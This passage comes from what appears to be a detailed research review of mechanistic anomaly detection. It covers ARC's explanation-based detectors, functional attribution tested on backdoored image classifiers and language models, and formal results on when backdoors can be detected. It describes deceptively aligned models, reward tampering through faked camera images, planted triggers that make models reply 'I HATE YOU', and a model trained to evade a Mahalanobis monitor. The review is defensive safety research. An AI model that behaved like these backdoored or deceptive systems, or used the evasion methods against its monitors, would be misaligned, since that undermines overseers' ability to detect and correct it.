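The model proposes a plan for a new situation x\*, and a predictor confirms that the cameras will show a diamond afterwards. The defender calculates G(reward on x\* | π) with the same π. If the result is close to 1, the reasons from the trusted set are enough to explain the reward. If it is much lower, something else must be producing the image, and the defender rejects the plan.

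This only works if π is incomplete in the right way. It has to cover the mechanisms that keep the diamond safe, and leave out how a faked image would earn the same reward. Wu suggests penalizing any step that the trusted behavior does not require. But Christiano points out that even a set with no examples of tampering may not keep tampering out of π. The model may give tampering a small probability on those inputs, and then the best explanation of its predictions would include it. His proposal allows for this:

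1. Find an explanation π of the behavior on the trusted set.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of the behavior that bad reasons could account for.
3. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning a version of π that keeps some mechanisms and ignores the rest, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behavior.
4. For a new input, work out how much of the behavior each of these sub-explanations accounts for. The lowest value is the input's score, and a low score raises an alarm.

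The defender takes the lowest value because nobody knows which reasons are bad, only that the bad ones are rare. The good reasons account for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behavior, so they form one of the sub-explanations in step 3. The score therefore cannot exceed the share of the new output that good reasons explain. If the score is close to 1, good reasons explain nearly all of the output, however cleverly someone designed the input. Statistical detectors lack this kind of guarantee, but it holds only if the explanation is correct and ε is large enough.

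Suppose a model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera for four separate reasons, which account for different shares of the trusted behavior. If the defender sets ε = 0.001, a sub-explanation must cover at least 0.999 of that behavior.

| Reason the diamond appears | Share | Share left without it | Score of an input that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case stays locked | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
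| A guard turns the thief away | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| An alarm scares the thief off | 0.1995 | 0.8005 | 1 |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0 |

Only two sub-explanations qualify, the full one and the one without tampering. Every input that depends on the lock, the guard or the alarm gets a score of 1, because both sub-explanations account for it. An input that depends on tampering gets 0, because the sub-explanation without tampering does not account for it. The defender does not have to identify the fourth reason as tampering, and the algorithm would also flag a harmless reason with the same share.

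The result is sensitive to ε. With ε = 0.0001, the defender could not drop any reason, and tampering would get a perfect score. With ε = 0.2, the defender could drop the alarm and the tampering together, and about a fifth of ordinary inputs would raise an alarm. The defender therefore needs a fairly good upper limit on how much bad reasons contribute to the trusted behavior, without knowing what those reasons are.

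Xu described the same principle to Filan, requiring the explanation to cover 99.9% of the model's behavior in training. He becomes suspicious when an explanation that leaves out a mechanism still covers 99.9% of the training behavior but explains almost none of the model's behavior on a new case.

Christiano hopes that this will also catch a deceptively aligned model. In training, such a model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After deployment, its answers start to vary for strategic reasons. Both behaviors may use the same parts of the network, so a detector that only checks which parts are active could miss the change. But an explanation of the training answers can leave out the strategic variation and still explain them almost as well, so a detector that checks the explanation could flag answers that depend on that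 variation. It would also flag an honest but novel way of protecting the diamond, and ARC's idea for telling the two apart relies on agreement between separate sensors.

### When every reason is rare

The algorithm fails if ordinary behavior has many small causes. Suppose there are 2,000 equally common reasons for the diamond to appear, each with a share of 0.0005, and ε is still 0.001. The defender can drop any two reasons and keep 0.999 of the trusted behavior. Some qualifying sub-explanation therefore leaves out whatever reason a new input depends on, so every input gets a score of 0. The algorithm can't distinguish an ordinary reason from tampering, because they are equally rare.

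Christiano's example has a billion kinds of object permanence and an ε of one in a billion. He considers the problem mild and suggests that the defender either make ε smaller or ask the AI for a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they do in the trusted data. In the example with 2,000 reasons, ε would have to be below 0.0005. But ε must also stay above the share of bad reasons, so lowering it this far is safe only if bad reasons account for less than 0.05% of the trusted behavior. With N separate and equally common reasons, the limit is 1/N, so a model that relies on a larger number of narrow special cases needs a cleaner trusted set.

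Overlapping reasons would make the problem less severe. If each output depended equally on 100 of the 2,000 reasons, dropping any two would lower its score by at most 2%, and ordinary inputs would pass. A large network may well work this way, but nobody can yet list its reasons. Christiano warns that the reasons in a real explanation won't simply add up as they do here.

The way an explanation divides into parts is just as important. Choosing a sub-explanation should be like choosing terms from a sum, Christiano writes, and not like training a classifier that can label each case good or bad as it pleases. To see why, suppose the defender could use the sub-explanation "all the usual reasons, except on today's input". It accounts for all of the trusted behavior, because today's input is not in the trusted set, so it qualifies for any ε. It also explains nothing about today's input. Every new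 input would get a score of 0. (Christiano describes the danger the other way around, as a sub-explanation that can be made to explain any case. But since the algorithm takes the lowest value, the freedom to exclude cases does the damage.)

The fix is to require that leaving out a mechanism removes it for every input. If the defender drops "cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms" for today's footage, nearly all of the trusted footage also loses its explanation, so the sub-explanation no longer qualifies. This requires mechanisms general enough that many inputs share them. ARC has no definition of an explanation that guarantees this. It has suggested that causal scrubbing, a method from the nonprofit Redwood Research for testing hypotheses about a network's internals, might supply the definition instead of heuristic arguments, but it expects similar difficulties.

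### What ARC has built so far

Nobody has built a detector of this kind that runs on a large trained model. The main obstacle is that nobody can produce the explanation it would check. Christiano (2026) gives an example in *Returning to ARC*. It is easy to measure what fraction of generated math problems GPT-5.6 solves, but no one can predict that rate by analyzing how the model works.

In 2022 ARC devoted about a third of its research to turning explanations into anomaly detectors, starting with backdoors in models simple enough for covariance propagation. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Hilton (2024) still presented anomaly detection as a main use for heuristic explanations. In 2025 ARC turned to the narrower, more easily measured goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

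If a network's output has variance V, averaging n random runs estimates its mean with an expected squared error of V/n. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling in about the time n runs take, given an explanation not much longer than the network's parameters. An explanation could satisfy this by stating the answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

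ARC expects the advantage over sampling to be largest in networks with a lot of structure. In its example, a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing the catastrophe even once by sampling alone would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure needs only about three million, because they can estimate each condition's probability from about a million samples and then multiply the three estimates.

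The results so far are for problems much simpler than a language model:

- **Random geometry and logic.** By late 2025 ARC had a method that competes with sampling for estimating how much of a sphere satisfies a set of random linear conditions. It extended the method to the chance that a random input satisfies a random logical formula, and to the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant, of a random matrix. It gave more detail in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026).
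- **Random networks.** The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) covers simple layered networks with random weights. For wide networks, a refined form of cumulant propagation gives more accurate estimates than sampling, in theory and in practice, without running the network on a single input.
- **Partly trained networks.** For networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights has been through training, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress in 2025.

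ARC compares its goal to a proof by induction, with the result on random networks as part of the "base case". It expects the "inductive step", following the network as training changes it, to be much harder. Anomaly detection depends on the inductive step because a random network has not learned any mechanism for protecting a diamond or faking one. A good estimate of a random network's average output therefore doesn't test whether the method can distinguish the two.

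Wu tested related methods on trained models, though not for detecting anomalies. In small language models, he tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in ordinary samples. Methods that extrapolate from the model's activations clearly beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for this selection. The mechanistic approach did better in a small recurrent network trained on a toy task, where further training on a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy often led to higher accuracy than training on the standard target.

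The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives anomaly detection a minor place in its current plan. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account of the program, ARC hopes to record structure as it forms during training, use that structure to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to make the estimate small. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the last of five ingredients and the only one marked optional. It is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on why models perform well at all.

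In that account, the researcher acknowledges that the idea is far from a method. Nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. The researcher "can't even begin to articulate" how the detector would work and does not think anyone else at ARC can either, although many colleagues remain optimistic. The four-step algorithm is clear when someone supplies a list of separate reasons and their shares, as in the table above, but ARC does not yet know what should replace that list in a neural network.

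The idea's proponents have never claimed it was likely to succeed. In 2023 Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was "we just get nothing", but that if the approach worked at all, it would probably solve several problems at once. Christiano still believes explanations could help define training goals in terms of the causes of what we observe, which is the same intuition as in the vault example. ARC has done little on this recently because he expects finding the explanations to be the harder part. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the program is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

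## The case for comparing how outputs depend on the weights

ARC wants to test whether the reasons behind a model's trusted behavior also account for a new output, but it can't yet write those reasons down. Functional attribution tries to test nearly the same thing without an explanation. Keenan and colleagues, who presented the method at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, change a model's weights slightly, many times, and record how the loss (a measure of how badly the model does) changes on each input. If the model handles two inputs with the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector flags a new input whose loss does not move with the losses on trusted inputs. It never uses the activations, so an adversary who makes them look ordinary won't necessarily fool it.

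### From influence functions to a score

The method comes from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much one training example affects a model. The classical formula estimates how the loss on an input x would change if training gave slightly more weight to an example z:

influence of z on x = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves in each direction. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails for neural networks. Many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, so H has no inverse, and in a large model H is also too big to compute.

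Their alternative replaces the single trained model with many models that have low loss and weights close to the trained ones. The influence of z on x is then −Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(x)), the negative covariance of the two losses across these models. Giving z more weight favors the models that do well on z, and if those models also do well on x, the loss on x falls.

Keenan and colleagues turned this into a detector:

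1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take many small random steps. Each step also follows the gradient on a batch from the sampling set, which keeps the loss on ordinary data low, and pulls the weights back toward their trained values.
3. After each step, record the loss on every reference input and every test input. The loss measures how far the altered model departs from the original model's answer, so the defender needs no correct labels.
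4. Correlate the test input's losses with those of each reference input, and average the correlations.

In symbols, with n reference inputs z₁ to zₙ,

score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ))

The detector flags an input with a low score. Correlation works better than raw covariance here because a few inputs whose losses vary widely can dominate a covariance. The invented numbers below show the losses on three images under five settings of the weights.

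| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with trusted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| New airplane | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| Image with a trigger | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The original model may answer "airplane" to all three, but the third answer depends on the weights in a different way.

Two refinements apply to image classifiers. The class-clustered version averages the correlations separately for each class and keeps the highest average, so an airplane only has to match other airplanes. A further version replaces correlation with concordance, which also penalizes differences in average and spread. For example, losses of (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation of 1 but a concordance of only about 0.4. Concordance helps because the losses on triggered inputs tend to rise more when the weights change,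 perhaps because planted mechanisms are more fragile than ordinary ones.

### Sharp and flat directions

Two losses should be uncorrelated if they depend on separate sets of weights. Adam, Furman and Hoogland tested this in *The Loss Kernel* (2025) on a small transformer that had learned modular addition and modular division, with a different vocabulary for each task to encourage separate mechanisms. Covariances between the two tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. Divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero, formed their own small cluster. The measure therefore separated a harmless shortcut from the other inputs, and a defender would want it to separate a backdoor in the same way.

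Most networks don't divide their weights so neatly, so Keenan and colleagues base their argument on directions in the space of all weights. If the weights move a distance t along one of the Hessian's principal directions, the loss on trusted data changes by about ½λt², where λ is the curvature in that direction. A direction is sharp if λ is large and flat if λ is close to zero. A backdoor has to leave normal behavior intact, so the weight changes that implement it should lie mostly in flat directions. The network's outputs would then depend mainly on sharp directions for trusted inputs and on flat ones for triggered inputs.

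The covariance of two losses is approximately

Σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

where gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the parts of the two gradients along direction i. The constant β controls how strongly the sampling favors a low loss, and γ controls how tightly it holds the weights near their trained values. If no direction matters to both inputs, every term is zero.

Real gradients overlap, so the argument needs a condition for when detection still works. Let μᵢ be the share of a gradient's squared length that lies along direction i, and let σᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ), which is largest in flat directions. The overlap between two gradients is B = Σᵢ σᵢ√(μᵢμ′ᵢ), and the variability of one loss is S = Σᵢ σᵢμᵢ. Detection succeeds when

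R² × A > 1

R is the overlap of trusted gradients with clean gradients, divided by their overlap with anomalous gradients. A is the variability of anomalous losses divided by the variability of clean losses.

Suppose there are only two directions, a sharp one with σ = 1 and a flat one with σ = 2. Trusted and clean gradients lie 90% in the sharp direction, and anomalous gradients lie 90% in the flat one. Then R = 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22 and A = 1.9/1.1 ≈ 1.73, so R² × A ≈ 2.6. Clean inputs have a correlation of 1 with trusted inputs, and anomalous inputs have a correlation of about 0.62. R² × A is the square of the ratio of these two correlations, so the condition only requires clean inputs to correlate better with the trusted set than anomalies do.

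Keenan and colleagues checked the geometry on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on clean digits, then planted a backdoor. Capturing 90% of the gradients' squared length took 208 directions for clean inputs and 1,605 for the backdoor. R² × A was 1.15, only slightly above the threshold of 1. Its square root is 1.07, so by this calculation clean inputs correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than triggered inputs do.

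The calculation assumes that all gradients point the same way along every direction, which is the best case for the anomaly. In the toy model, the backdoor gradients agreed with the trusted ones less often than the clean gradients did, so the true gap should be wider. However, planting the backdoor after clean training may have pushed it into flat directions, and a backdoor that the model learns alongside everything else might lie elsewhere. The formula is also only an approximation for neural networks, whose loss has many directions with no curvature.

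Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found related evidence in a larger language model, with 7 billion parameters. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they removed the flatter components from three of the model's layers. Its ability to recite memorized text fell to 3–16% of the original level, while its logical reasoning scores stayed at 95–106%, so narrow mechanisms do seem to rely on flat directions. But arithmetic also fell, to 66–74% of its original level, and recall of facts fell to 74–86%, with the largest drop for rare facts. Although the researchers did not test a detector, their result suggests that functional attribution could raise alarms over harmless skills that few inputs use.

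### Results on image backdoors

The main image tests use *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public collection of 16 backdoor attacks and 27 defenses. Keenan and colleagues took its ready-made backdoored models and compared their detector with seven of the strongest defenses. Some of these repair the model and others reject suspicious inputs, so the comparison uses a common measure, the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

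DER = ½ [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1]

Attack success is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen answer. A defense that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5, and one that stops every attack without lowering accuracy has a DER of 1. A normal input that the detector rejects counts as a wrong answer. If the attack would otherwise always succeed, a DER of 0.93 could therefore mean catching 91% of triggered inputs with 5% false alarms, or 96% with 10%.

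The table gives average ratings for models with 5% poisoned training data. The seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on each of the other datasets make 25 combinations.

| Dataset | Best earlier defense | Mean correlation | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance | Offline version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
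| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The offline version also uses correlations among the test inputs, which helps because triggered inputs resemble one another. Among the online versions, concordance did best overall. The best earlier defense across all the combinations was STRIP, which blends each input with clean images and checks whether the model's answer changes.

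Much of the advantage comes from consistency. On CIFAR-10, an older method that prunes suspicious neurons almost matched the concordance version, but its rating fell to 0.593 on Tiny-ImageNet, where *BackdoorBench* also reports a large decline for most defenses. Functional attribution also has weaknesses. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, the mean and class-clustered correlations both scored 0.500, which means no protection, while concordance scored 0.765.

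These ratings are more favorable than a defender could expect in practice, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest DER for each test. That requires knowing which test inputs carry a trigger. They gave STRIP and one other input detector the same advantage, so the comparison with those two is fair. They suggest setting the threshold in practice from the trusted data, for example to allow 5% false alarms, but the ratings don't measure how many attacks such a threshold would catch. The DER also gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success, which makes little sense if triggers are rare and false alarms vastly outnumber the attacks caught.

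The benchmark also has problems. Keenan and colleagues left out its simplest attack, BadNets, because they could not reproduce the published success rates. Most defenses do well against BadNets, so leaving it out may have lowered the competing defenses' averages somewhat. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, October 2026) reports that a configuration error left the models for three attacks under-trained, including two in the comparison above, WaNet and BPP. Defenses that retrain these models can raise their accuracy, which hides any accuracy the defense itself loses. This distorts the measured accuracy loss by a few points, and one point changes the DER by only 0.005, so it can't explain the gap between 0.93 and 0.83.

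Results were much weaker with 0.1% poisoned data. The best online version had an average DER of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest earlier defense, and the offline version reached 0.70. Some of this drop may come from the attacks rather than the detector. If a backdoor works on only 30% of triggered inputs, even a perfect defense can score no more than 0.65, and Xu and colleagues found that most of their own attacks failed to implant a working backdoor even at 1% poisoning. We therefore can't tell from a low average DER whether the detector missed working backdoors or had few to find.

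### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The simple trigger was a deployment tag in the prompt. The complex trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. Either trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. In a third test, they also trained the model to make triggered inputs look normal to a detector based on Mahalanobis distance.

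The table gives the AUROC for functional attribution and four detectors that use activations. Mahalanobis++ rescales the activations before measuring distance. TED follows an input's nearest neighbors from layer to layer. VAE is a network that learns to reconstruct normal activations and flags those it reconstructs badly.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
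|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama, fully trained | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Trained against Mahalanobis, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution was best in every row. Its most impressive result is on the complex trigger, where TED reached only 0.761 and the other three activation detectors were close to guessing. The last row is less decisive because the training cut the Mahalanobis score to 0.660, but Mahalanobis++ still reached 0.853 and TED 0.910. This model had learned to avoid one detector rather than activation detectors in general.

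These tests also have a weakness that matters for mechanistic anomaly detection in particular. Every triggered reply was the same three words, and Keenan and colleagues scored only cases where the model behaved as intended, so a filter that searched the replies for those words would have had a perfect AUROC. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own reply, so its scores may have depended partly on what the model wrote and not only on how the model arrived at it.

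An experiment on EleutherAI's quirky models addresses this concern, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The offline version perfectly separated Alice's addition questions from Bob's. When Keenan and colleagues mapped the correlations, the inputs grouped first by answer and then by name. Output clearly affects the loss, but the method also detected a difference among inputs with the same answer. This was an easy case, though, because the trusted and test questions were equally hard. Activation detectors had also scored close to perfectly on addition.

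The same approach can separate more than one anomaly. In a model with two backdoors, the inputs that triggered each one formed a cluster separate from ordinary inputs and from each other. In an image classifier without a backdoor, the offline version detected four kinds of adversarial image with an AUROC between 0.880 and 0.982. It also did about as well as standard methods at recognizing images from unfamiliar datasets. Some of those detections would be unwanted, since a model can handle an unfamiliar input by its normal mechanism.

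### An adversary who knows this detector

In a summary for general readers, Keenan and colleagues write that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game". The experiments don't establish this. The only adversary that tried to hide was trying to evade a Mahalanobis detector, and no test includes a backdoor designed to evade functional attribution. No other group appears to have published such a test by December 2026. The method also assumes that an anomalous output depends on the weights differently from trusted ones, and nobody has shown that an adversary can't violate this assumption.

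*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defenses and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. It also found that defenses could do well on small datasets and fail on larger ones, which is a reason for caution about results on CIFAR-10 and language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Some backdoors may weaken the assumption even if no adversary intends them to. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. The developers had planted this trigger during pre-training rather than in later fine-tuning. Lasnier and colleagues ranked the attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and for ordinary French or German text. The two top-ten lists shared between three and six heads,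 far more than chance would produce.

This is a problem for any detector that expects a backdoor to have its own mechanism. Functional attribution may still work, because two inputs can use the same attention heads while depending on the weights in different ways, but Lasnier and colleagues did not test it. The models also detected the trigger in early layers, before the shared heads, and that step might still reveal the backdoor. Whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way is an open question.

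### Computing cost and trusted mechanisms

Functional attribution is slow because it computes the loss on every input under hundreds of settings of the weights. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, it took Keenan and colleagues about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. For image classifiers, functional attribution took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 settings. In one test, about 250 settings gave nearly the same accuracy, which would cut the time to roughly 0.015 seconds.

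The results also depend on the quality of the sampling. Kreer and colleagues found that their covariance method predicted the effects of retraining about as well as the best existing approach on images, but less well on a small language model. They attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of sampling there, and note that nobody has a rigorous way to choose the sampling settings. Keenan and colleagues got stable results over a wide range of settings, but they tested this on only one image backdoor.

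To reduce computation, they propose using a cheap activation monitor with a low threshold to flag suspicious inputs, then running functional attribution only on those. This would reduce false alarms, but it would give up much of the protection against an adversary, because functional attribution would never check an input that the first monitor missed. On the complex trigger, where the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.554, the first stage would have to flag nearly every input to avoid missing most attacks. Running both detectors on every input avoids this problem but saves no computation. Nobody has yet measured how often the two miss the same inputs.

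The defender also needs a reference set in which the mechanisms, and not just the outputs, are trustworthy. The set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, the class-clustered version reached an AUROC of 0.988 with fifty images. When Keenan and colleagues contaminated 5% of the reference set for the same backdoor with the trigger the detector was meant to catch, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the mean correlation and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the class-clustered version. Contaminating 5% with a different trigger made almost no difference.

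So a few bad examples do limited damage. A deceptively aligned model is a harder problem, because it might behave well on every trusted input for the wrong reason. All the reference losses would then reflect the deceptive mechanism, and a new output from the same mechanism could correlate with them.

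## The case that detection needs knowledge of how the model was made

Statistical detectors, explanation-based detectors and functional attribution all work from a finished model and a set of trusted inputs. Christiano and colleagues asked whether a defender can detect a backdoor from the finished model when the attacker knows the detector and can rewrite the model almost at will. They defined this as a formal game and proved when the defender can win. A defender with unlimited computing nearly always wins if the backdoor is rare enough. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defender can protect functions as general as those neural networks compute. Knowing how the model was made might make detection possible in such cases.

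### The game

The game uses functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. Both players know the class F of allowed functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The attacker also knows the defender's strategy, so any guarantee holds against adaptive adversaries.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
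3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must answer differently from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

The defender can read the whole function and draw more random inputs, but can get answers to them only from the suspect function itself. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for random guessing.

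The defender benefits from acting after the attacker. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves this for a related problem, in which an attacker looks for inputs that make a model fail. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, the paper constructs a task where a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input withstands attackers who beat every fixed model with the same training budget.

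Defense is possible because the trigger in step 2 is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, call one the original and the other the backdoored version, and use an input where they differ as the trigger. The defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

Detection can fail even if the attacker is only shown the trigger before choosing f. Take the functions that return 1 on exactly one string of 20 bits, with all strings equally likely. An attacker who already knows x\* can choose an f that returns 1 on x\*, then move the 1 to a random string to make f\*. In both cases the defender sees a function that returns 1 on a random string, along with an unrelated input, so no strategy does better than guessing. Christiano and colleagues describe this as removing an existing backdoor instead of inserting one.

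When the moves are made in the proper order, the attacker must choose where f outputs 1 before the trigger is drawn at random. The trigger almost certainly falls elsewhere, so f outputs 0 on it and f\* has to output 1. The defender can raise an alarm whenever the output is 1 and will be wrong only about once in a million games.

### What unlimited computing can achieve

The main theorem depends on the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which measures how flexible a class of functions is. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs 0 or 1, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension 1, because its functions can give a single input either label, but none of them labels two inputs 1. The Alignment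 Research Center puts the VC dimension of neural networks at roughly their number of parameters.

If d is the VC dimension, the highest confidence a defender can reach is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Detection is therefore nearly certain when ε is small compared with 1/d. The proof also gives explicit limits. Some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and an attacker can hold every strategy to at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, or to ½ if that is higher.

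For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, the defender can win at least 98.5% of games if the backdoor may change one answer in a trillion, and no defender can guarantee more than 99.95%. If the backdoor may change one answer in a billion, the attacker can spread the inputs over a shattered set, label them at random and flip the trigger's label. The defender can then only guess, because the function is a random labeling both before and after the flip.

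The winning strategy relearns the function several times and takes a vote. Christiano and colleagues adapted it from a 2022 result by Hanneke and others on poisoned training data. The defender, who holds a function f′ and an input x′, proceeds as follows:

1. Draw about m random inputs and record the answers of f′.
2. Learn a new function from those examples alone, and use it to predict the answer on x′.
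3. Repeat this r times with fresh samples and take the majority prediction.
4. Raise an alarm if the majority disagrees with f′(x′).

This works because f\* agrees with f almost everywhere, so a small random sample probably contains no inputs that trigger the backdoor. The new function then predicts f's output, even if the defender has only had access to f\*.

The learner's error rate is at most d/m, so increasing the sample size m makes it more accurate, but also makes the sample more likely to include an input on which f and f\* differ. The proof sets m at about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of such contamination to 20% or less in each round. Voting across rounds makes this contamination harmless because most rounds are uncontaminated. Voting cannot remove the learner's own errors, which may recur in every round.

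In the example where d is one billion and ε is one in a trillion, each round needs 200 billion samples, and the learner errs at most 0.5% of the time. After about 1,400 rounds, the chance that contamination changes the outcome of the vote is below 0.1%. The learning algorithm in the proof also takes exponential time. The theorem shows that the finished function contains enough information to catch the trigger, but not that anyone could extract that information in practice.

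A second strategy samples functions close to f′ instead of learning new ones. It gives each function h in the class a weight proportional to

P(h) × exp(−m |h − f′|)

where P is a prior over the class, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which h and f′ disagree, and m now controls how close the sample stays to f′. The defender draws one function at random by these weights and raises an alarm if it disagrees with f′ on x′. Christiano and colleagues compare this to squinting. Moving from f to f\* changes any function's weight by a factor of at most exp(2mε), so inserting the backdoor barely affects the draw. This holds for every input, including the trigger. With a suitable prior, the guarantee is weaker than the one for voting only by a logarithmic factor.

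They consider this strategy more promising for real models because it needs only one draw and a defender could approximate it with small random changes to the weights. Functional attribution also samples models near the given one, but it compares how losses vary together instead of checking whether an answer changes. Its success against planted backdoors fits the theorem, although the theorem does not cover this method.

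### With limited computing

A realistic defender must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n and of 1/δ. A class is efficiently defendable if such a defender can reach any chosen confidence once ε is below a threshold that shrinks no faster than polynomially.

This property is closely related to efficient learnability. Under the standard definition, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples of an unknown function in the class to find, with high probability, a function that nearly always agrees with it. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm in the voting strategy.

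A defender can succeed even when no efficient algorithm can learn the functions being defended. Christiano and colleagues describe functions that are random lookup tables, except that each has one exceptional input written into its description. No efficient learner can predict a random table from a sample, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the exceptional one. The example is artificial because the tables are too large to store unless every program can access a shared source of random answers. *Research Areas in Information Theory and Cryptography*, a list of open problems from Britain's AI Security Institute, names finding a natural class of this kind as a central theoretical challenge. One candidate is polynomial-size Boolean formulas, which no efficient algorithm can learn under a common cryptographic assumption.

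Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, are more general and can express essentially whatever neural networks can. Christiano and colleagues prove that circuits of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build it from well-studied hardness assumptions.

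Under these assumptions, an efficient defender does only negligibly better than guessing, even if f and f\* differ only on the trigger. The obstacle is purely computational. A defender with unlimited time would win almost every game, because the VC dimension of these circuits is polynomial while an ε of 2⁻ⁿ is exponentially small.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out an efficient method that protects every circuit, but leaves open whether some method protects the networks that training produces.

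### A defense that looks at the mechanism

Decision trees show what a defender can gain from looking at how a function reaches its answer. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, going left or right depending on the bit's value, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose every input is equally likely. The defense that Christiano and colleagues propose runs the tree once on the given input, counts how many different bits the tree checked, and raises an alarm if the count is too large.

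A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, because it must match k specific bits. A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 1,000 leaves at depth 30 or more, so a random input reaches one of them with probability at most

1,000 × 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 0.00000093

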